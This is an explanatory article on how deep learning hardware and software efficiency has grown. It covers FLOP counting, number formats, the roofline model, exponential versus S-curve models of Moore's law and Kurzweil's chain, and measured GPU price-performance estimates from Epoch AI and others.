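# Trends in deep learning hardware and software efficiency: successive S-curves or a single exponential

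## What is measured, and two ways to describe its growth

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights on large amounts of data, then run it to answer questions or do other work. Training and running a network both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so their cost depends heavily on how much arithmetic a dollar buys and how well the rest of the machine keeps up.

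Computers have improved on these measures for decades, so regularly that people often describe the improvement as exponential, with the same percentage gain each year. It can also be described as a series of S-curves. Each technique improves slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all, and by that time engineers have moved on to another one. Both descriptions can fit the same past data and still give different forecasts for the next twenty years.

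### One multiplication, from storage to result

Suppose a network has to multiply a matrix of weights, 8,192 rows by 8,192 columns, by a second matrix that holds 128 columns of input, one for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The weights are initially stored in a file on a hard disk or solid-state drive. At two bytes per weight, this matrix takes up 134 megabytes, and a large model has many such matrices. Storage capacity is the number of bytes a device holds. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) charts the price per terabyte of disks, flash drives and internal memory since the 1950s. Engineers also use areal density, the number of bits stored per unit of surface. Neither figure measures how fast a device can deliver its data. In hard disks, speed has lagged far behind capacity because the disk and its head have to move, as the Computer History Museum's *2015* points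 out.

The computer next copies the weights into the memory of an accelerator, a chip built for this sort of arithmetic. The accelerator is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA. Data-centre GPUs use High Bandwidth Memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second for its current Rubin GPU. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor.

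Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M·N·K multiplications, each followed by an addition, so NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts 2·M·N·K floating-point operations (FLOP). The example needs about 17 billion FLOP. A chip's computing speed is the number of these operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). Dividing that speed by the chip's purchase price gives its price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar.

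A kernel is a program that carries out a single operation on an accelerator. A matrix kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles, loads the matching pieces of the inputs, and feeds them to tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. A specialist can write the kernel by hand, or a tensor compiler can generate it from a description of the array operations. How the tiles divide among the chip's processing blocks can greatly affect the running time. An older NVIDIA GPU, the A100, has 108 of these blocks. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a multiplication that splits into exactly 108 tiles finishes in one pass. Widening the matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 produces 117 tiles. The last nine need a second pass, during which the rest of the chip is idle, and the running time roughly doubles.

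Compiler efficiency is the speed of the generated kernels, measured either as a share of the chip's maximum speed or relative to other kernels on the same chip. Hu (2026) gives an example of the relative measure in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*. Hu trained a language model with 8 billion weights on one type of accelerator, using four-bit numbers. Each GPU processed 27,600 tokens per second with an existing library, Transformer Engine, and 37,900 with Hu's fastest custom kernels, a 37% gain on the same hardware.

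### Peak performance, number formats and utilisation

The speed on a chip's data sheet is its peak performance, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* shows the calculation for the A100. The chip has 108 blocks, each of which performs 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, and it runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives 312 trillion FLOP/s (312 TFLOP/s).

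That figure holds only for 16-bit numbers. A number format sets how many bits each value takes and how they are laid out. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. BF16 has a wider range than FP16 but less precision. More bits give more precision, but as Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of over 180 AI accelerators, explains, they also take more storage and computation. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so practical FP4 schemes attach a shared scale factor to each block of 16 or 32 values. Formats with fewer bits can run faster. The Rubin GPU's peak is 4 quadrillion FLOP/s (4 PFLOP/s) in BF16, 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 35 PFLOP/s in NVIDIA's version of FP4. Using fewer bits may also reduce accuracy. One of Hu's fast FP4 runs ended with a training error 2.11% above that of the BF16 run.

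A chart of peak performance can therefore rise almost ninefold for the same chip if it starts in BF16 and ends in FP4. Switching from dense to sparse peaks inflates the growth further. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 35 PFLOP/s for dense computation and 50 PFLOP/s when the chip can skip zeros. A growth rate means little unless the reader knows which number formats it compares and whether the peaks are dense or sparse.

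Real programs fall short of peak performance, and utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve. For whole training runs the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for language-model infrastructure, defines as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on choices about what to count. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes this repeated work and reports 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, or 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Also on B300s, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, reached 858 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip with a model of 1.2 trillion weights.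 This is 38% of the BF16 peak that the Beam report uses, 2,250 TFLOP/s, but Tao and colleagues used an eight-bit format, which has a higher peak.

The denominator matters most in Hu's results. Hu divides by the BF16 peak, so an FP4 run's score of 86.3% does not mean that the software was using nearly all of the chip's capacity. When the denominator is the peak of the format in use, utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a program at 21% can gain at most a factor of 4.8 from better use of the same hardware in the same format.

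### The roofline

Part of the shortfall has nothing to do with bad software. A processor can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory, and for some operations they arrive too slowly. The useful quantity here is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned it into a rule that programmers still use:

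attainable speed = the smaller of (peak performance) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity the rule draws a sloping line that runs into a flat one, hence the name.

Take the multiplication from above on a Rubin GPU in BF16. The two inputs and the output together come to 138 million bytes, so the intensity is about 124 FLOP per byte. Bandwidth times intensity is 19.2 trillion × 124, or 2.4 PFLOP/s, which is less than the peak of 4. The chip needs 7.2 microseconds to move the data and only 4.3 to do the arithmetic. Even a perfect kernel leaves it idle 40% of the time. Changing the number of input columns, or the format, changes the outcome a good deal:

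| Input columns | Format | FLOP per byte | Attainable speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BF16 | 1 | 0.019 PFLOP/s | 0.5% |
| 128 | BF16 | 124 | 2.4 PFLOP/s | 60% |
| 8,192 | BF16 | 2,731 | 4 PFLOP/s | 100% |
| 128 | FP8 | 248 | 4.8 PFLOP/s | 27% |

With a single column, the chip uses each weight it fetches only once, so memory bandwidth limits the speed (the operation is memory-bound). With 8,192 columns, it uses each weight thousands of times, and arithmetic becomes the limit (the operation is compute-bound). In the FP8 row, halving the bytes doubles the attainable speed, but the peak speed more than quadruples, so utilisation drops even though the work finishes faster.

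Stated peak performance is an upper bound. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak even in the best case.

The rule also explains why computing speed alone is a poor measure of progress. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth, the second of which had slightly more than four times the peak performance of the first. Programs with an intensity below 1 ran no faster on the second processor, and a program needed an intensity of 4.4 to reach its peak, up from 1.0 on the first. GPUs have undergone a similar but larger change, because their arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth.

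### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Starting from x₀, with continuous growth rate r, its value at time t is

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. So these charts nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and any slowdown appears as a bend.

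At a continuous growth rate of r per year, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, or 0.693/r. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16-bit peak performance doubled every 1.43 years. This gives r = 0.693/1.43 = 0.485 per year, so performance grew by a factor of e^0.485 = 1.62, or 62%, each year. Dividing 100% by 1.43 gives 70%, which is too high because it ignores compounding. The doubling time can also be calculated from the yearly growth factor, as ln 2 divided by ln 1.62, or about 1.4 years.

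The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. It adds a ceiling L:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint, when the quantity has reached half its ceiling. The growth rate is r multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unused. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity grows at 99% of r, at the midpoint it grows at half of r, and close to the ceiling it barely grows. On a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve starts as nearly the same straight line as an exponential and later flattens, so early data from the two are very hard to tell apart.

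### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known exponential in technology, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as an argument about cost. Moore (1965) noted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but that beyond some point defects ruin too many chips, so in any year some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Extrapolating from five data points, Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

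*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divides the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20, finer lines a factor of 32, and cleverness in design, which used space that earlier circuits wasted, the remaining factor of about 100. Moore saw no near limit to chip size or line width. But little wasted space remained, and cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so Moore predicted that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade. The memory technology behind this estimate then failed, and the slowdown came early, but the two-year figure proved about right. According to Our World in Data, transistor counts have roughly followed it for more than fifty years.

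Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip. People often extend it to the speed or price of computers, sometimes with an eighteen-month doubling time that appears in neither of Moore's papers.

### The same past, different futures

A quantity that has been doubling every 1.43 years could be fitted with an exponential, or with a logistic curve that has the same early growth rate and a ceiling ten times today's level. The two curves differ by 11% today, 7% a year ago and 1% five years ago, and the scatter in real chip and price data could easily hide these gaps. Over the next 20 years, the exponential rises by a factor of about 16,000 and the logistic curve by a factor of ten. Even with a ceiling a hundred times today's level, the two forecasts would differ by more than a factor of 100.

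If the quantity were price-performance, a computation that costs $1 million today would cost about $60 under one forecast and $100,000 under the other. Real price-performance has grown more slowly than peak performance because chips have also become more expensive. Plans for the cost of training and running AI systems, and guesses about who will be able to afford them, depend on which forecast is used.

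A chain of S-curves can stay close to a single exponential as long as each new technique arrives before the gains from the old one run out, so the S-curve view need not be pessimistic. The past growth rate is enough to forecast a true exponential, but forecasting a chain of S-curves requires asking, as Moore did in 1975, where the gains came from, how much room each source has left, and whether anything is ready to replace the ones that are running out. The answers may well differ between computing power per dollar, memory bandwidth, compilers and storage.

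## How a series of S-curves can look like one exponential

*Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, a 1986 book by the management consultant Richard Foster, did much to popularize the idea that technologies climb an S-curve and then give way to successors. Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into it. The curve starts out flat because engineers are still learning and much of what they try fails. Near the technology's limit, money improves performance more when spent on a rival technology with a higher limit, even if the rival performs worse today. Because the horizontal axis is effort, a firm that spends faster reaches the plateau sooner. Most later work puts time on that axis, which amounts to assuming steady effort.

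### Why a single technology speeds up and slows down

Muir, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The real cost of sequencing*, explain the S-curve through costs. While a technology is new, development costs keep its price from falling much. Once it is mass-produced, better production methods repeatedly cut the cost of each unit, and the price falls exponentially until the technology reaches its technical limits. Muir and colleagues argue that exponential cost trends lasting decades are often several such curves laid on top of each other, and give hard disks and DNA sequencing as examples.

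Researchers disagree about why the slowdown comes. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collect several explanations. Foster suspected that maturing may be innate to every technology. Sahal blamed limits of scale and growing complexity. Fleming thought that inventors use up the worthwhile combinations of existing parts, while Golder and Tellis pointed to abandonment, in which people leave a technology because others are leaving it. A rival can also change what buyers want. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution until LCD screens made compactness matter, and a firm that has to compete on a new quality makes slower progress on the old one. (Sood and colleagues themselves model progress as irregular steps with waits between them, so they do not take the smooth curve for granted.)

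Forecasts depend on why a technology plateaued. A plateau that comes from physics is permanent, but if engineers left for something newer, the old technology can still be improved, and they can return to it if the successor disappoints.

### Kurzweil's chain

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve but argues that computing as a whole does not. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The chart covers five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one neared its limit, another took over, and speed per $1,000 kept rising. Moore's law is the fifth S-curve in this account, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it. In *One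 Half an Argument*, a reply to critics published by Edge, Kurzweil adds that the separate S-curves become visible as researchers plot more machines.

Kurzweil argues that successors keep appearing because of a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In the simplest version of the model, computing power per dollar is proportional to accumulated knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds exponentially growing spending, which makes the growth rate rise. This matched the chart, where the doubling time fell from three years, before 1950, to about one year by 2001.

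The feedback between knowledge and computing power is real, but these equations include neither limits on each technology nor new technologies that replace it. They assume that knowledge turns into computing power at a fixed rate for ever, which is the point in dispute. The acceleration they predict has also not held up. Extended to 2026, Kurzweil's fitted formula gives a doubling every ten and a half months, but the peak performance of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubles only every 1.43 years (about 17 months), and their price-performance doubles more slowly still.

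The weaker claim, that a chain of S-curves can produce steady exponential growth, needs no theory of feedback. It follows from arithmetic.

### Adding up the waves

Take an endless series of logistic curves, numbered by k. Each has the same growth rate r. Each has a ceiling q times as high as the one before it and reaches its midpoint T years later. If wave 0 has ceiling K and its midpoint at t = 0, the total is

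P(t) = Σ K·q^k / (1 + e^(−r(t − kT))), summed over all whole numbers k, negative ones included.

Now move forward by T years. Wave k + 1 then stands exactly where wave k stood before, except that its ceiling is q times as high. The same goes for every other wave, so the whole sum is multiplied by q:

P(t + T) = q · P(t)

An exponential with growth rate g = (ln q)/T follows the same rule, so P(t) is that exponential multiplied by a ripple that repeats every T years. Over any whole number of cycles, the average growth rate of P(t) is g. The rate r of the individual waves changes the shape of the ripple but not this average.

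The sum has to be finite for any of this to work. Old waves cause no trouble, since their ceilings shrink by a factor of q at each step back. Future waves might, because their ceilings grow without limit. But a wave that lies one step further ahead is also T years earlier in its life, which makes its present level smaller by a factor of about e^(−rT). Each future wave thus contributes q·e^(−rT) times as much as the one before it, and the sum converges only if this number is below 1, or

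r > (ln q)/T

Each technology must improve faster in its early years than the chain as a whole. If this early growth rate, r, were lower than the chain's, technologies centuries in the future would dominate today's total. Real history has a finite number of waves, so its sum cannot be infinite, but a chain that broke this condition would not look like a succession of technologies.

Adding the waves is a simplification, since an engineer picks the better of two technologies rather than using their sum. With q = 10 this makes little difference, because the old technology soon contributes only a tenth of the total.

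### A worked example

In this example, each wave raises the ceiling tenfold, takes six years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and has its midpoint nine years after the previous wave's. These numbers are close to the averages that Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted to Intel's processors in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*. A logistic curve takes (ln 81)/r years to make that climb, so r = 4.394/6 = 0.73 per year. The chain's average growth rate is (ln 10)/9 = 0.256, or 29% a year, well below r.

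The table follows one full cycle, starting at the midpoint of one wave and ending at the midpoint of the next.

| Year | Level of the chain | Steady exponential | Growth rate of the chain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 2.15 | 0.14 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 2.78 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
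| 5 | 2.56 | 3.59 | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.38 | 4.64 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 5.99 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 7.08 | 7.74 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.31 | 2.2 |

The growth rate swings between about 0.14 and 0.39, or between 15% and 47% a year, so anyone who lived through year 3 and then year 7 would notice the difference. But an exponential drawn through the middle of the ripple is never more than about 20% off the actual total. On a logarithmic chart of six cycles, where the total rises a millionfold in 54 years, that gap is little more than 1% of the chart's height.

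The ripple shrinks very fast as the waves get broader. If each wave takes 12 years to climb from 10% to 90%, with everything else the same, the chain stays within 1% of a true exponential and its growth rate barely moves from 0.256. No real data set could show the difference. At 17.2 years the waves reach the convergence limit. A perfectly smooth record is therefore no evidence against underlying S-curves, since they may just overlap a lot.

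According to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), the overlap is best when a new process is about 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. For waves with a six-year climb, the midpoints should therefore be 7.7 years apart. In the example they are nine years apart, so the successor is only 1.2% complete when the old wave reaches 90%, and growth slows in years 2 to 4 as a result.

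### What breaks the exponential

All of this depends on three constants, q, T and the endless supply of waves, and nothing in the mathematics keeps them constant.

If each wave raised the ceiling fourfold instead of tenfold, average growth would fall from 29% to 17% a year. If the waves keep getting smaller, total growth can be limited even if new technologies never stop arriving. Suppose the first successor multiplies the ceiling by 10, and each later one multiplies it by the square root of the previous factor. Even an endless series of successors would then raise the ceiling only 100-fold.

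Delays do less harm if they do not accumulate. If one successor arrives five years late and delays every later one by the same amount, growth returns to its old rate, but the level stays 3.6 times lower than it would have been. If each wait is instead 50% longer than the last, the level still grows without limit, but only as a power of time, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. On a logarithmic chart, the line keeps rising but becomes less and less steep.

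A missing wave has surprisingly little lasting effect if the next one arrives on schedule. Nine years after the midpoint of the last wave before the gap, the chain is 80% below its normal level, but after another nine years it is only 16% below. Assuming that the next wave arrives on schedule is optimistic for chips, because engineers build each technique partly out of the one before.

Now suppose that no more waves come. At the midpoint of the last wave, a chain of S-curves that is about to end is only 2% below one that continues forever. Three years later the gap is 11% and both are growing slowly, so the price record shows almost no sign that one of them is ending. Nine years after the midpoint, the continuing chain has grown tenfold, while the other has grown by a factor of 1.8 and has almost stopped growing.

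The chain of S-curves in airspeed records did stop. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of engines each took over when the previous one reached its limit. The last generation topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because no government or company cared enough to pay for something faster. Kurzweil's feedback argument does not explain this case well, since aircraft designers had better tools every year.

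Techniques can also multiply one another's effects, as the factors in Moore's 1975 account of chip progress did. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) analyzes the product of a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The paper is about AI capabilities, but the mathematics is general. Before the first midpoint, every factor grows exponentially, so their growth rates add up and the product grows very fast. As each midpoint passes, one factor's growth slows and the product's growth rate steps down. After the last midpoint, the product levels off. Data from only the early years would closely fit an exponential, even though no new techniques were coming. The product can keep growing at a steady rate only if new factors start growing as fast as old ones level off.

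### Guessing a ceiling from early data

It would help if the ceiling of the current wave could be read off its early history. For the most part it can't. Write F for the fraction of the ceiling L that a logistic curve has reached. Taking logarithms of the curve gives

ln x(t) = (ln L − r·t₀) + rt + ln(1 − F)

Without the last term, this is a straight line, the same as for an exponential. The ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ affect the line only through ln L − r·t₀, so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the line unchanged. The ceiling can therefore be estimated only from ln(1 − F), which is close to zero while F is small.

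The ceiling has little effect on early data. For example, suppose an analyst has ten yearly measurements, ending today, of a quantity that follows a logistic curve exactly and doubled every 1.43 years early on. The analyst fits the best exponential to them on a logarithmic scale.

| Share of ceiling reached today | Growth still to come | Largest gap between the data and the exponential |
|---|---|---|
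| 1% | 100-fold | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3% |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 17% |

If each measurement is off by about 10%, the exponential looks like a good fit in every row but the last. By the time the ceiling shows up in the data, the curve has already reached half of it.

Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 S-curves to artificial data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), however, reports that forecasts from fitted S-curves tend to be poor unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it, even when the curve fits past data well.

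The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis, who has fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as they can. Modis recommends running several fits and keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Researchers have recently fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the same data on AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time, and found that this length has grown exponentially since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models from METR's data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which implied that progress would stop at twice the level of that June. They presented the curve as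 a plausible alternative and said it was not a rigorous forecast. It had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they had chosen it to minimise the error in hours, which depends almost entirely on the newest models, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of task length.

The next model to come out overshot the curve, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. The early plateau did not happen, but the exponential may not hold in the long run, because a logistic with a higher ceiling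 would fit the new data too. An earlier reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data, one of them with a ceiling, and all four fitted about equally well. Models would manage month-long tasks in about September 2028 under plain exponential growth, but would almost never manage them under the curve with a ceiling.

### Where the two descriptions disagree

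The two descriptions conflict only when people attach further claims to them, such as the claim that pauses recur. In the worked example, a forecaster who measured growth from year 1 to year 4 and extended it for 18 years would predict an 18-fold gain. Measuring from year 5 to year 8 would give 440-fold. The true gain over 18 years is 100-fold from any starting point. If pauses do recur, three years of slow or fast growth are a poor guide to the next twenty.

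Another claim is that the chain as a whole has a ceiling. Modis notes that a large S-curve can be broken down into smaller ones, so an entire chain may itself be one large S-curve. Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate limit, set by matter and energy, but places it beyond this century. Past data are even less useful for predicting this ceiling than for predicting that of a single S-curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who know nothing about the mechanism should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. In one version of this rule, a trend that is A years old has a chance of s/(A + s) of ending within the next s years. For Moore's law, counted from 1965, this gives roughly one chance in four that it ends within 20 years. The estimate depends on when the trend began and what would count as its end, and it uses nothing that engineers know about chips.

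That knowledge matters most for the remaining disagreement about whether the next successor will arrive on time. At the midpoint of one wave in the example, the next technology has reached about 0.1% of its eventual ceiling and adds 2% to the total. That is too little to see in a chart of prices, but the technology already exists in a laboratory or on a trial production line, where people can test it and ask what it would cost to make.

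## Computing power per dollar: the measured record

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. This is also the headline price-performance figure in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Most other estimates fall between 26% and 41%. They use largely the same figures for chip speed, but differ in which chips they count and what prices they use.

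### The average purchase

The series covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of the chips sold and divides it by their total price:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

The result is the average price-performance of the individual chips, weighted by each chip's share of that quarter's spending. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, NVIDIA's GB200 accounted for 47% of spending and its older H100 and H200 for 21%, so the GB200 counted more than twice as much.

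Performance here means total processing performance, which is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. US export rules also use this unit. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score for both. The H100, for example, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

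Average price-performance rose from 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential fitted to the 12 quarterly figures gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate depends on the method, and using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024.

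The figures for individual chips explain the long pause and the jump. Each row below compares a chip with an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Year | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | about 0.06 | launch price |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 0.63–0.65 | customer's price |
| NVIDIA H100/H200 | 2022 | 0.80, rising to 1.00 | customer's price |
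| NVIDIA H20 (for export to China) | 2024 | 0.31–0.32 | customer's price |
| NVIDIA GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1.72–1.76 | customer's price |
| NVIDIA GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2.30–2.33 | customer's price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 4.2–4.4 | Amazon's own cost |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 5.7–5.9 | Google's own cost |

A chip's computing power per dollar hardly changes in Epoch AI's data once the chip is on sale. Epoch AI assumes a constant price for every chip except the H100, whose price it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The other small rises come from inflation, which slightly reduces the real value of an unchanged price each quarter. Nearly all of the growth in the average therefore came from buyers moving to better chips. The GB200 and GB300, both from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 and 79% of it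 by the end of 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of the H100 and H200 fell from 71% to 1%.

### NVIDIA's GPUs since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential to each quantity in the data. Each GPU model counts once, regardless of how many units NVIDIA sold.

Speed grew by 62% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, as mentioned, and by 51% in 32-bit arithmetic. Both rates are about ten percentage points higher if we count the extra speed that recent GPUs gain by skipping zeros. In 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI, speed grew by 40% a year in GPUs with many 64-bit units and by 20% in other GPUs. Launch prices also rose by 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years.

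Del Sozzo and colleagues could find launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. Among those, price-performance improved by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, which means it doubled every two years, and by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price gives almost the same rates, so the missing GPUs probably do not distort these results much.

A separate analysis covered the fastest GPU of each year, 18 models in all. Their speed grew by 69% a year, faster than for GPUs in general. Their launch prices rose by 23% a year, so speed per dollar grew by about 38% a year, slightly below the general rate.

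These prices are in nominal dollars from each GPU's launch year. Measured the same way, Epoch AI's recent series grows by 45% a year instead of 49%. The gap between 45% and 41% is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Such close agreement is surprising because the two studies weight the chips so differently, and it may be partly luck. The long 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for GPUs released before 2016, when NVIDIA introduced hardware for 16-bit numbers. If that change of format doubled the speed, it alone would raise the annual growth rate of an 18-year trend by about four percentage points.

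### Why the estimates differ

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published an influential earlier estimate for Epoch AI in 2022. They merged two existing datasets into one covering 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Previous estimates of the time needed for a tenfold gain ranged from 5 to 15 years. One of them, by Bergal in 2019, put the doubling time at 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic, but the 16-bit figure was based on only nine data points.

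| Estimate | Chips counted | Period | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | bit-adjusted | 49% | 1.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | fastest NVIDIA GPU of each year | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 38% | 2.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 |
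| Epoch AI | successive chip generations | since early 2010s | not fixed | 32% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | best value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 |

The fifth row, from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026), comes closest to a current trend for the best chips on sale. In an earlier version of that trend, leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI.

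Number format strongly affects the measured gain. The November overview reports that NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. That is a gain of 60% a year, nearly twice the trend given on the same page. These figures imply that the H100 is about a hundred times faster than the P100, which is true only if the H100's 8-bit speed is compared with the P100's 16-bit speed. Using 16-bit speeds for both, the gain per dollar is about ninefold, or 43% a year.

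The most extreme growth rates come from the same sort of comparison. Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that GPU performance grew a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace this to a comparison between 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. The second figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the values. Halving it and adjusting for FP4's shorter numbers leaves a 130-fold gain, before accounting for higher prices.

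Even the bit-adjusted unit does not remove the effect entirely. On the B300, FP4 runs 3.1 times as fast as FP8, rather than the twofold speedup that halving the bits would suggest, so the chip scores about 56% higher when rated in FP4. Epoch AI's figure for the GB300, the version of the B300 that NVIDIA sells in racks with its own CPUs, appears to use the FP4 speed. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would drop from 2.33 to about 1.5, below the GB200, and growth in the whole series would fall from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower rate is probably the better guide for developers who cannot use four-bit numbers without losing accuracy.

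The choice of chips also matters, and studies define "top GPU" differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues mean the fastest GPU of the year at any price, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mean the GPU with the most speed per dollar. These can be very different products. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the device with the most computation per dollar was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX.

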